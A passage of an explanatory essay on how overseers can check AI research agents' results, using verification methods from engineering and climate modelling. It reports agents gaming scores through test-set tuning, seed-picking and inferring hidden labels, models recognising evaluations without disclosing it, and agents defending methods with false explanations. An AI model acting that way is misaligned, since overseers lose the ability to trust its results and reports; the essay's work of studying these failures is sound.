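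The system solved all 12 problems that Yang had used to develop the Judge, but Yang rightly calls this result uninformative. Better evidence comes from 72 new problems, six from each of 12 outside scientists, who had already solved them with their own tools. An independent coordinator collected all the problems before the system attempted any. The system solved 64 of the 72 with the Judge (89%, 95% confidence interval 80% to 95%) and 53% without it.

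The failures also became easier to see. Of the eight unsolved tasks, the Judge rejected five, two ran out of memory, and only one ended in a wrong answer. Three of the rejections were correct because the problems had no well-defined solution. An overseer can deal with a refusal much more easily than with a plausible wrong number. However, Yang is the paper's sole author and works for the company developing the system, which Yang acknowledges in the paper as a significant conflict of interest. The Judge's error bounds also hold only if the specification describes the right problem, and a language model writes the specification. Engelhardt's rule is that the system under test should never be the only authority on whether it passed. Here the scientists' own solutions provided the outside standard.

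### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Comparing an agent's result with a known answer can show that the result is correct without showing that the agent understands why. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, tested this by asking coding agents to rediscover something particle physicists already knew.

The agents had a simulation of a light detector buried in ice, where passing muons and electrons produce flashes of light. They had to find out whether the photons' arrival times reveal which particle caused a flash. One good method is to calculate the fraction of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first one. A muon sends a sharp burst of early light towards the detector, so at 10 metres this fraction averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

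Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 five times with each of four prompts. With an open-ended prompt, none of the five agents found a timing method that worked across the range of distances. When the prompt supplied the method, all five applied it correctly and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres, where only about four photons arrived per flash. A test in which agents reproduce a known method would therefore have badly overestimated their ability to discover one.

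Three of the open-ended agents came close, but they counted the photons in the first fifth or quarter of each flash's total duration instead of the first nanosecond. At 10 metres this separated the particles well, with averages of 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents wrongly explained that electrons produce the sharper early burst, when in fact muons do. The measure worked because electron flashes contained about eight times as many photons, so they were more likely to include a few very late ones. These stretched the total duration, so most of the light fell in the first quarter. At 25 metres the photon counts were similar and the difference in averages vanished.

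Eulig found this pattern, a result that looked right but had a wrong explanation, in four of the 20 Claude runs and in three of eight runs with two Gemini 2.5 models. In the fourth Claude case, the prompt included a false hint. The agent rejected the hint because it contradicted the agent's data, but then defended its choice of method with claims that its own tables contradicted.

These numbers show that the failure happens but don't measure how common it is. Eulig alone labelled the runs, which all came from a single simulated setting, and newer models may do better. An overseer can still test an explanation by checking a prediction it makes beyond the case that prompted it. Eulig tested the agents' seven explanations at distances the agents had not used as support, and four failed. Exposing the other three required the correct method, which nobody has in a real discovery. Eulig designed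 both checks after studying these failures, so catching all seven is not a fair estimate of how well the checks would do on new ones. A wrong explanation can also pass at every distance an overseer tries.

### Known answers for alignment research

The fuzzy judgements in alignment research have no formula to start from. Bowkis and colleagues suggest several substitutes but have not yet tried them.

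One possible test uses research projects that people finished after the agent's training data ends. Testers would give the agent the notes, documents and code from the middle of a project, have it continue from there, and compare its work with what the human researchers did. This is close to real research, but the "known answer" is only as reliable as the original project. If the human team misread its experiment, an agent that read it correctly would lose marks. The method therefore works best for questions that a later experiment settled.

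Another substitute is a task that experts can grade and novices cannot. The novices stand in for overseers who cannot check the work themselves, and the experts supply the answer. Researchers could then measure whether a proposed aid, such as a debate between two AI systems, helps the novices judge better. The comparison assumes that the gap between a novice and an expert resembles the gap between an expert and a much more capable AI. This may not hold, because the experts understand all the concepts in the test, whereas future research may use concepts that no human understands.

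The third proposal is to test the reviewers with planted errors. One team prompts an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team tries to find them with the help of AI. This would give an estimate of *f*, the share of wrong results that reviewers accept. If reviewers missed 10 of 40 planted errors, the estimate would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 40%. The set should also contain sound papers, like Salari and Knupp's placebo, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

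Errors planted to test reviewers may be easier to spot than those in an agent's ordinary work, because training tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice. If so, the test overestimates how often reviewers catch natural errors. A bad result would be more informative than a good one, since reviewers who miss simple planted errors are unlikely to catch subtler natural ones.

*Preparing for Automated Alignment* makes this argument for a blind test in which AI safety researchers examine faulty AI-generated work or a faulty model. Its author now thinks that the proposed experiment mostly doesn't work in its current form, but that a similar one might. The closest precedent the author gives is a contest by Marks and colleagues in which several teams used interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to investigate a model that had been tampered with. The contest resembles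 a manufactured solution because the organisers chose the flaw first and then built a model with it. However, it lacks a predicted rate, because there is no theory of how much harder the next flaw should be to find.

### When the solvable cases are the easy ones

Known-answer tests use problems that people could solve, so they tend to be easier than the work an overseer needs the agent for. In Yang's tests, the system with the Judge solved all 18 textbook problems, 27 of 30 standard graduate-level problems and 19 of 24 research-level ones. Without the Judge, it solved only 29% of the research-level problems. Anyone who had tested it only on textbook problems would have expected far too much of it. Even the research-level problems were ones that a scientist had already solved.

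Manufactured solutions largely avoid this bias, because the tester can make the answer as complicated as necessary. Alignment researchers have less freedom to choose their test cases. Bowkis and colleagues note that people can currently test alignment methods reliably only on models weaker than humans. They add that these models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people in obvious ways, so a method that catches them may fail on a model that does neither.

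### When the agent may already have the answer

Unlike a simulation program, a language model may have seen the solution to a test problem in training, so a correct answer may show only that the model remembers it. Manufactured solutions are a good defence because a tester can invent a new formula for every test. Completed research projects that a model has not seen are scarcer, especially for the newest models, whose training data ends most recently. Bowkis and colleagues suggest running some experiments with weaker models whose training data ends earlier, which makes more projects available. But the results may not apply to the models that an overseer wants to use.

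The answer can also leak during the test. In a demonstration about a bending reactor duct, Li and colleagues let MOOSEnger look at a published input file for the same problem, and they present the result as an illustration of the workflow, not as evidence that the agent can build such a model independently. In their ten manufactured problems, the prompt included the exact solution because MOOSE needed it to calculate the error. Nothing suggests that the agent misused it, but an agent optimizing only for its score could have tried to return the formula as its output. The tester should keep the answer out of the agent's reach where possible and limit how often the agent can see its score, since repeated attempts can raise a score even without a leak.

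### When the model recognises the test

Roache remarked that it would take "some strange coding" to invalidate a successful convergence test, such as a hidden limit on a parameter that the test never reached. Ordinary simulations rarely contain anything like this, because a program that solves flow equations cannot distinguish a test from a real job, whereas a language model often can.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model's output may therefore give no sign that it has recognized a test.

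A test can still be valid if the model recognises it. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would behave the same way in tests and in real use. The danger is a model that can tell the two apart and acts differently in each. An overseer therefore also needs to know how often the model suspects a test when there is none. Apollo Research (2026) warns that the problem becomes harder to detect as models improve, because more capable models are likely to be better at hiding what they have noticed.

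How much it matters that an agent recognizes a test depends on what the test measures. If an agent writes a flow program, the overseer can test the finished program with manufactured solutions. What the agent suspected while writing it makes no difference, unless the agent planted the kind of hidden limit Roache had in mind. But if the test measures the agent's own care or honesty, recognizing it could change the result completely. The agent might check its work thoroughly on the 20 tasks that look like a test and less carefully on the next thousand.

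Mixing known-answer cases into ordinary work makes them harder for both the agent and human reviewers to recognise. Reviewers may also read more carefully when they know someone is counting their mistakes. Errors can be planted in papers this way, provided someone removes them before anyone relies on the papers. Disguising a test of whether a model would take an opportunity to cause serious harm is much harder, because the testers have to fake the opportunity well enough to fool a model that has learned to look for fakes.

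## Does the result survive changes that should not matter?

Engineers mostly simulate problems that nobody has solved, so they have no known answer to compare with the output. They can still change something that should make no difference. A real aluminium plate has no grid, so the predicted depth of the hole should not depend on the size of the grid's cells. If a finer grid gives a noticeably different depth, part of the original prediction came from the grid. An overseer can test a research agent's result in the same way, for example by having the agent repeat the study with another random seed or a reworded prompt.

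### Refining the grid without a known answer

NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* describes the standard procedure, which is to run the simulation on two or more successively finer grids. With three grids, an analyst can estimate the order of accuracy and the remaining error.

Suppose a simulation gives 1.0400 for some quantity, then 1.0100 when the analyst halves the step, and 1.0025 after another halving. The output changes by 0.0300 and then by 0.0075. If the error is roughly *C* *h*^*p*, each halving divides the change by 2^*p*, so the observed order is

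*p* = ln(0.0300/0.0075) / ln 2 = 2.

The heated-rod test needed the exact solution to find this number, but here the three outputs are enough.

Richardson extrapolation, which also gave the earlier estimate of 400 degrees for a peak temperature, works out what the program would give with a step of zero. If *f*₁ is the output on the finest grid and *f*₂ the output on the middle one, the error left in *f*₁ is about

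(*f*₂ − *f*₁) / (2^*p* − 1) = 0.0075/3 = 0.0025.

Subtracting this from 1.0025 gives an extrapolated value of 1.0000.

Roache proposed the grid convergence index in *Perspective* so that engineers would report such studies in a uniform way. It turns the estimated error into a percentage with a safety margin:

GCI = *F* × |(*f*₂ − *f*₁)/*f*₁| / (*r*^*p* − 1),

where *r* is the ratio of the two step sizes (here 2) and *F* is a safety factor. *Aggregation Effects on Heat Transfer in Viscoplastic Nanofluid Entrance Flows* (2026), a recent application, uses a factor of 1.25 for three grids. In the example, the index is 1.25 × 0.0075/1.0025/3, or about 0.3%. The analyst would therefore report 1.0025, give or take 0.3%. As *On the quantification of discretization uncertainty* (2021) points out, the band is centred on the finest grid's output and not on the extrapolated value.

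The method depends on the error shrinking regularly. If the third output had been 0.9800, both changes would have been 0.0300, so the observed order would have been zero and the formula would have divided by zero. The grids must also be fine enough, which often takes too much computation, as Phillips and Roy (2014) note. Lockard (2010) reports that the expected order may not appear until relative errors are as small as 0.1%, which most flow simulations rarely achieve. In three dimensions plus time, halving every step multiplies the work by 16, so the finest of three grids takes 256 times as much computation as the coarsest.

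### Which inputs matter?

The analyst can vary the model's inputs as well as the grid. Suppose the analyst did not know the rod's exact speed or how the metal behaves under pressure, and plausible values of both gave depths between 6 and 8 mm. Working out this range is uncertainty analysis, which is part of uncertainty quantification. Sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs are responsible for the range. It might show that the speed accounts for 70% of the variance in depth. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) complain in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* that modellers often confuse the two.

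Many modellers put every input at its central value and then move one at a time. This works for a linear model, in which each input has the same effect whatever the others are. It can fail completely when inputs interact. Take

*Y* = *X*₁ × *X*₂,

where the two inputs are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. At the centre both are zero. Moving *X*₁ changes nothing, because *X*₂ is still zero, and the same happens the other way round. The analyst would conclude that neither input matters, yet *Y* is 4 when both are 2, and −4 when one of them is −2.

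The mathematician Ilya Sobol' developed indices that avoid this mistake by letting all the inputs vary. The first-order index of *X*₁ is

*S*₁ = Var(E(*Y* | *X*₁)) / Var(*Y*).

It gives the share by which the variance of *Y* would fall, on average, if somebody learned the value of *X*₁. The total index also counts interactions. It is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if somebody learned every input except *X*₁. With two inputs this is

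*T*₁ = E(Var(*Y* | *X*₂)) / Var(*Y*).

In the example, *Y* has variance 1. The average of *Y* is zero whatever the value of *X*₁, so the first-order index of *X*₁ is 0. Once *X*₂ is known, the variance of *Y* is *X*₂², which averages 1, so the total index of *X*₁ is 1. By symmetry, *X*₂ has the same indices. The total indices add up to 2 because both include the interaction. An input with a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1 matters only in combination with others.

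The problem gets worse with more inputs. Saltelli and colleagues picture the possible values of three inputs as a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre never leaves the sphere that just fits inside, which fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills 0.25% of the space.

They then reviewed highly cited papers from 19 fields and kept 280 that contained a sensitivity or uncertainty analysis. In 57 of these (20%), the researchers had moved one factor at a time although the model was not linear. In another 125, the reviewers could not tell which method the researchers had used or whether the model was linear. The share of faulty papers is 37% if one excludes the unclear papers and 65% if one counts them as faulty. The version that Saltelli and colleagues published in 2019 gives 42%. The reviewers advocate the more thorough methods, but even their most generous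 count is high for papers that other researchers treat as examples to follow.

Modellers have understandable reasons for changing one input at a time. A single change is easy to interpret, and a program is more likely to crash when several inputs change at once, although those crashes are useful because they often expose bugs. A less respectable reason is that a thorough analysis may produce an inconveniently wide range of answers.

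### Rerunning a research agent

To check whether the new training technique makes a model more honest, an overseer could vary the random seed, the agent's instructions, the language model that runs the agent, the dataset, and analysis choices such as whether a refusal counts as an honest answer. Ten choices with two options each give 2^10 = 1,024 versions of the study, and changing one choice at a time covers only 11 of them. The technique might work in all 11 but fail when the scoring leaves out refusals and the questions are also hard. A quarter of all versions contain both changes, so a random sample of 40 would include about ten of them.

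Repeating a run is a good start, because agents' results vary more than a single run suggests. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared six pairings of a coding agent with a language model. Their average scores differed by at most 0.0095 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A typical pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107 across runs, so anyone who ran each pairing once could easily have ranked them wrongly. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026), agents built models to predict financial data. When the prompt fully specified the task, the choice of language model explained only 18% of the variation in prediction quality, and differences between runs were the main source.

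A success is also less repeatable than a failure, at least on hard problems. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, reran two agents on 80 problems with new random noise in the data. Repeat runs succeeded 70% of the time when the agent's first run had succeeded, and 6% of the time when it had failed. One success was therefore strong evidence that an agent could sometimes solve the problem, but weak evidence that it would solve it the next time.

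### Many analysts, one dataset

When a run is repeated, the agent still makes most of the choices in the analysis. Social scientists have studied what happens when different people make such choices. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not, as Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recount in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The teams disagreed because they made different but reasonable decisions about how to analyse the data.

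AI agents disagree about the red cards too. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), 86% of the agents' analyses and 76% of the original human reports leaned towards "yes". The agents' conclusions formed two tight clusters, a moderate "yes" and a weak "no", while the humans' conclusions were more evenly spread. However, the data are well known, and Bertran and colleagues found in pilot runs that some agents recalled the published findings instead of doing the analysis.

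Bertran and colleagues therefore added two less familiar datasets and ran AI analysts 4,946 times. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. The remaining runs still reached different conclusions, and on one question, about television news and political views, they differed even on the direction of the effect.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) modelled their experiment on a study in which 164 teams of finance researchers tested six hypotheses about a market. The teams' estimates differed by about as much as the statistical uncertainty within a single analysis. Gao and Xiao gave six similar hypotheses to 150 Claude Code agents, along with ten years of trading data for a large US fund. The human study took an estimated 27 years of work, while the agents took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

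The choice between measuring trading volume in dollars and in shares explained 95% of the variation in the agents' estimates. Agents that used dollars typically found that volume had grown by 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found that it had shrunk by 4.6%. Both can be right, because rising prices can increase the value of trades even as the number of shares traded falls. The agents disagreed because "volume" was too vague, so their disagreement isn't evidence that either calculation is fragile. The overseer has to decide which meaning is relevant.

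A more precise question removes only some of the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues told every analyst exactly which quantity to estimate, and the results still varied widely. When Gao and Xiao's agents used autocorrelation, which measures how far one price movement predicts the next, to judge whether the market had become more efficient, they differed on whether to keep its sign. Agents that ignored the sign typically found a rise of 1.6% a year, and those that kept it found a fall of 0.6%. An overseer who read only one of these reports would have no reason to suspect that the answer depended on this choice.

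### Listing the choices in advance

Running 150 agents to discover the options is wasteful because many agents make the same choices. Gao and Xiao's alternative is a form of multiverse analysis, which means running every reasonable version of a study. One agent lists the possible choices, another rejects the indefensible ones, a third runs the rest, and a fourth checks the code.

They applied this to ten published papers from a management journal and obtained 1,755 estimates. In most of the papers, most versions found an effect in the published direction, but far fewer were also statistically significant. The share of versions that kept both the direction and the significance ranged from zero for two papers to 78% for one outcome in another. Five of the papers explicitly claimed that their results were robust, but their own data did not support the claim. The analysis cost between $28 and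 $96 per paper, so an overseer could afford to commission one instead of accepting such a claim.

The method counts every accepted version equally, even if two are nearly identical or experts would strongly prefer one of them, so the shares are not probabilities that the papers are right. Gao and Xiao warn against treating the results as automatic verdicts.

The list of choices may also be incomplete. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 decisions that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit their fixed categories, and that one of these decisions changed a conclusion. A similar project, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), ran its agents once per paper. Its limitations section says it is unknown how much the list of choices, or the outcome, would change if other agents repeated the work.

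### Can the prompt decide the conclusion?

A researcher's expectations should not change what the data show. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, using data that 73 human teams had used to study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each under several prompts. With a neutral prompt, most estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, as were most of the human teams' estimates.

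Another prompt told the agents to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The table shows how often each agent found a significant negative effect and how often it concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

| Agent | Negative estimates, neutral prompt | Negative estimates, confirming prompt | "Support" verdicts, neutral prompt | "Support" verdicts, confirming prompt |
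|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18.7% | 26.0% | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 23.4% | 24.7% | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed little, but its verdicts nearly reversed, mostly because it often set no rule in advance for what would count as support. Twelve of its 20 plans under the confirming prompt had no such rule, and at least ten of those runs ended in "support". An overseer who compared only the estimates from different runs would have missed the change in verdicts.

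Merely telling the agents that they believed the hypothesis did not noticeably change their estimates or verdicts. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that an assigned belief did change estimates, using data on the same question. The researchers gave each agent a pro- or anti-immigration belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

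The results may conflict because the studies were designed differently. Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs, and each of their agents fitted 100 models and reported one, so the belief could influence which model the agent chose. Alizadeh and colleagues compared a belief with a neutral prompt and averaged all the estimates from a run. Bertran and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference, but the gap between their most sceptical and most confirmation-seeking prompts was 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

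Reviewers are unlikely to notice a prompt's influence in the final report. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of Miao and colleagues' reports, and at least two of three human experts agreed for 31 of the 40 reports they read. The overseer can learn more by rerunning the agent with the opposite expectation in the prompt. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes a more formal test, which replays the agent on random parts of the data to estimate how strongly the agent's choices are skewed towards analyses that look favourable.

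### What outsiders can repeat

Such tests are easiest when the original team has kept good records. Ding and colleagues found that teams release their code far more often than their seeds or execution traces, and the pattern was similar among the 22 surveyed systems that use large language models. Without these records, an outsider can use the code to run a new version of the study but can't retrace the original.

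Seeds alone may not be enough, since *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models wrote different analysis code even when all settings stayed the same. A trace is then the only reliable record of which options the agent tried, including whether it ran many seeds and kept the best result.

Agents can also run their own sensitivity checks, but they may do so poorly or not at all. Guangming Daily's *AI当“科研搭子”，你真的放心吗？* (2026) quotes an unnamed economics researcher who had looked through nearly all of the more than 200 AI-written papers released by a team at the University of Zurich. Many economists study a policy by comparing changes in a group it affected with changes in a group it did not. They should then test whether the two groups were changing in similar ways before the policy and whether the result holds under other reasonable assumptions. The researcher said these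 tests were often missing from the AI-written papers or included only as a formality.

This is one anonymous person's opinion of one collection, and other agents do plan many checks. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, 90% of Claude Code's plans included repeating the analysis with each country left out in turn, which none of the human plans mentioned. But the agents also fitted clusters of up to 18 identical models, mainly by repeating checks around one preferred analysis. Like moving one input at a time, this can produce many checks while exploring very little.

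### More effort need not bring convergence

Grid refinement is informative because, for many numerical methods, mathematicians have proved that the output approaches the exact solution of the equations as the step shrinks. Simulations that average random trials have a similar guarantee. As Engelhardt notes, their standard error falls in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of trials. No one has proved that a research agent's answer approaches the truth as the agent gets more time, attempts or reviewers.

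Averaging many runs, like averaging many people's answers, reduces random errors but not shared ones. Engelhardt therefore ranks asking the same agent again below both using a different method and rerunning a random simulation with a new seed.

More work within a run may even increase the differences between answers. Miao and colleagues had their agents analyse the data in ten rounds, each building on the previous ones. Agents with opposing beliefs began with nearly identical results, but the gap grew over the rounds.

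Gao and Xiao tried to bring their 150 agents' estimates closer together by giving the agents written AI reviews. Afterwards 42% of the agents changed what they measured, but the spread of the estimates hardly moved. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports. Among agents that settled on the same kind of measure, the spread shrank by 80% to 99%. Much of this convergence was imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Extrapolating from such a sequence, as Richardson did from successively finer grids, would therefore be meaningless.

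### Stable but wrong

A result that flips when the random seed changes deserves little trust, but a stable result can still be wrong. In the plate example, refining the grid made the output settle on the wrong depth.

Agents can be just as consistent about their failures. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Codex tried to reproduce results from 54 papers three times. Its accuracy stayed between 58% and 65%, so it got more than a third of the tasks wrong each time. *cua-speedrun* (2026) shows the same pattern for individual tasks. GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks with five seeds and fully completed 42 every time and six never. An overseer who trusted any result that stayed the same across seeds would have had no warning about those six.

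Some assumptions stay the same because nobody thinks of changing them. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated change over time by fitting a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of the teams in the human study used relative changes from one period to the next. The instructions may have nudged the agents towards trends, but rerunning them with other seeds would not have revealed the alternative. Saltelli and colleagues similarly warn that a sensitivity analysis of a simulation does not test assumptions that the analyst did not vary.

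A result can also look stable because the model remembers it from training. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) found that AI reanalyses of published studies came closer to the original effects than human reanalyses did. The agents may have followed the original methods more faithfully, or they may have seen the answers in training. Neither this study nor the finance multiverse project had a test to tell these explanations apart. An overseer with a limited budget may therefore learn more by trying data collected after the model's training than by trying another seed.

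## Results fitted to the test

New data also help to test a method that somebody has adjusted until it scores well on the old data. Climate modellers openly make such adjustments, which they call tuning, and have long disagreed about how much a good match with past data counts in a model's favour afterwards. Overseers of research agents, which can make hundreds of adjustments in a week, now face the same question.

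### How climate modellers tune

A global climate model typically divides the atmosphere into cells 25 to 300 km wide. Most clouds are smaller than a cell, so the model uses simplified formulas for their average effect. The formulas contain numbers that nobody can measure well, such as a factor for how fast ice crystals fall. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) defines tuning as choosing such numbers so that the model's output comes acceptably close to selected observations or theory.

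If the crystals fall faster, the model has less ice cloud, so it absorbs more sunlight and loses more heat to space. Modellers use the factor to balance the two flows. The balance has to be very accurate because a change of one watt per square metre typically changes the average surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5°C. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, but that figure is uncertain by several watts, so measurements alone cannot determine the parameters. In a 2014 poll, 22 of 23 modelling centres said they adjusted parameters to get properties such as this balance right.

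In *Tuning the climate of a global model*, Mauritsen and colleagues (2012) tuned one model in three ways and got three plausible versions. The choice of tuning affected climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) less than they had expected.

Modellers disagree most about whether to tune a model to the warming of the twentieth century. Hourdin and colleagues approximate that warming as

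Δ*T* ≈ *F* / (*κ* − *λ*),

where *F* is the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases, pollution and other influences, *κ* measures how readily the deep ocean takes up heat, and *λ* is a negative number that lies closer to zero in more sensitive models. Suppose that *κ* is 0.7 in two models. Model A has *λ* = −1.3 and *F* = 1.7, which gives a warming of 0.85°C. Model B is much more sensitive, with *λ* = −0.7, but it assumes that particles from air pollution reflect more sunlight, so *F* is only 1.19. Its warming is also 0.85°C. If greenhouse gases later raise *F* to 4 in both models, model A predicts 2.0°C and model B 2.9°C. The past record cannot tell the two apart, but they disagree about the future by almost a degree.

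Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match*, describe how their team openly tuned the Max Planck Institute's climate model to match past warming. After correcting several programming errors, the team found that the model's climate sensitivity had roughly doubled, to about 7°C. The older version had already warmed more than the real planet. They aimed for a sensitivity of about 3°C and reached 2.8°C, mainly by making shallow clouds mix faster with the surrounding air. They call a match with past warming a necessary but insufficient test of a model's projections. They also found that offsetting a high sensitivity with strong cooling from pollution would have made the second half of the twentieth century too cold. Checking when the warming occurred can therefore reveal some errors that cancel out in the total.

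Of the centres in the 2014 poll, 35% rated past warming as very important or decisive in developing their model, and 30% would not consider it at all. Even among teams that ignore past warming, selection may favour models that match it. *Climate modelers open up their black boxes to scrutiny* (Curry, 2016) quotes modellers who observed that a model unable to reproduce the warming would probably never be published, and who concluded that the match had "effectively lost its purpose as a model quality measure". Most other datasets lose that purpose too, because modellers who know the data make decisions with them in mind.

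Hourdin and colleagues warn of overtuning, in which a climate model gets "some things right for the wrong reasons". Improving one part can then make the whole model look worse, because the modellers had adjusted the other parts to suit the old version. They recommend that each team publish its tuning targets and say which parameters it had to push to their limits. An overseer could ask a research agent for a similar record of how many methods it tried and which scores it saw along the way.

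### Can the same data tune and confirm a model?

Many scientists hold that data used to tune a model cannot also count as evidence for it. Steele and Werndl (2012), in *Climate Models, Calibration and Confirmation*, reply that this is far from obvious. Werndl, in *Evidence and its role in calibration and confirmation*, starts from two models, *y* = *mt* and *y* = *nt*², where *m* and *n* have to come from the data. Suppose that measurements at times 1, 2 and 3 give 2.1, 3.9 and 6.0, each accurate to about 0.1. The best straight line has *m* close to 2 and fits all three. The best curve has *n* close to 0.73 and misses the first measurement by about 1.4. The same three measurements therefore both set *m* and give a strong reason to prefer the straight line.

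Steele and Werndl argue from Bayesian statistics, where a model earns support according to how probable it made the data. For a model with adjustable settings, this is an average over all of them:

P(data | model) = Σ P(data | setting) × P(setting | model).

Suppose a rigid model has one setting, which gives the observed data a probability of 0.2. A flexible model has ten equally plausible settings. One of them also gives the data a probability of 0.2, and the others make the data practically impossible. After tuning, the two models fit equally well. But averaging over all ten settings, which penalises the flexible model for needing to be tuned, gives the data a probability of only 0.02 under that model, so the data favour the rigid model by ten to one.

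The demand for new data is still partly justified. *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science* (Steele and Werndl, 2016) shows that ordinary hypothesis tests can also use the same data twice, but that cross-validation gives some support to the intuition that models should be tested on new data. In cross-validation, researchers repeatedly fit a model to part of the data and test it on the rest. The paper also cautions that strong claims of confirmation may often be unwarranted for climate models, for reasons other than double use. A model can outperform a rival and still not be good enough to rely on.

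An overseer would struggle to apply the Bayesian calculation to a research agent, because the calculation requires a list of the available settings and a judgement of how plausible each was beforehand. Climate modellers can often give a range for each parameter, but an agent can rewrite the whole method, and nobody can list everything it might have written. A held-out test is cruder but does not need the list.

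### The best of 150

Tuning can mislead even if the agent never improves anything. Suppose an agent tries 150 equally good methods and scores each one once, so the scores differ only because of noise. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value.

| Methods tried | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
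|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 2.2 |
| 150 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

For example, let each method make a model answer 60% of all possible questions correctly, and let the benchmark contain 200 questions. The standard deviation of a score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The best of the 150 would score about 69%. On 200 new questions it would average 60% again. The excess would be smaller if every method faced the same 200 questions, because an easy set would help all of them.

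Usually some methods really are better. If the methods' true quality has variance *τ*² and the noise has variance *σ*², both normally distributed, the share of the winner's lead over the average method that is real is, on average,

*τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²).

With equal variances, half the lead is real. Choosing the winner is still sensible, but the overseer should expect it to do worse next time. A new test gives an unbiased figure only if nobody uses its result to choose again.

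### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment of April 2026, which produced the "alien" methods described earlier, shows research agents tuning at full speed. Wen and colleagues trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, which stood in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies was better.

The score was the performance gap recovered,

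PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*),

where *w* is the weak model's accuracy, *s* is the accuracy of the strong model after training on weak labels, and *c* is its accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a method that gets it to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the agents had far more working time and could invent methods, while the researchers adapted existing ones. The results do show that agents can make very fast progress when a computer can grade every attempt.

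The researchers had removed the correct test labels from the agents' workspaces. But the agents could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and see the score each time, so the 0.97 was tuned to the test set. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated scoring turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods.

The agents also found shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted. Some exploited patterns in the data unrelated to the weak model's labels, such as the fact that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often the right one. Other agents trained with many random seeds and kept the model that scored best by chance, worked out a few hidden labels from changes in the score, or ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The team detected and disqualified these entries, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment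 Researchers* (2026).

Stricter rules helped less than one might expect. When the researchers patched one weakness, the agents found others. Limiting submissions worked only when the agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, they budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks. The mathematics and coding shortcuts also worked on the harder problems the researchers had set aside to test whether methods would generalise. Those problems differed from the training problems but contained the same regularities.

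Wen and colleagues got better evidence by testing two of the methods on other tasks, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. The best method, found on the chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

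The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the model's judgements too crudely, so the method might still work at that scale. Even so, its score on two small models was a poor guide to its result on a large one.

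### A test that is harder to fit

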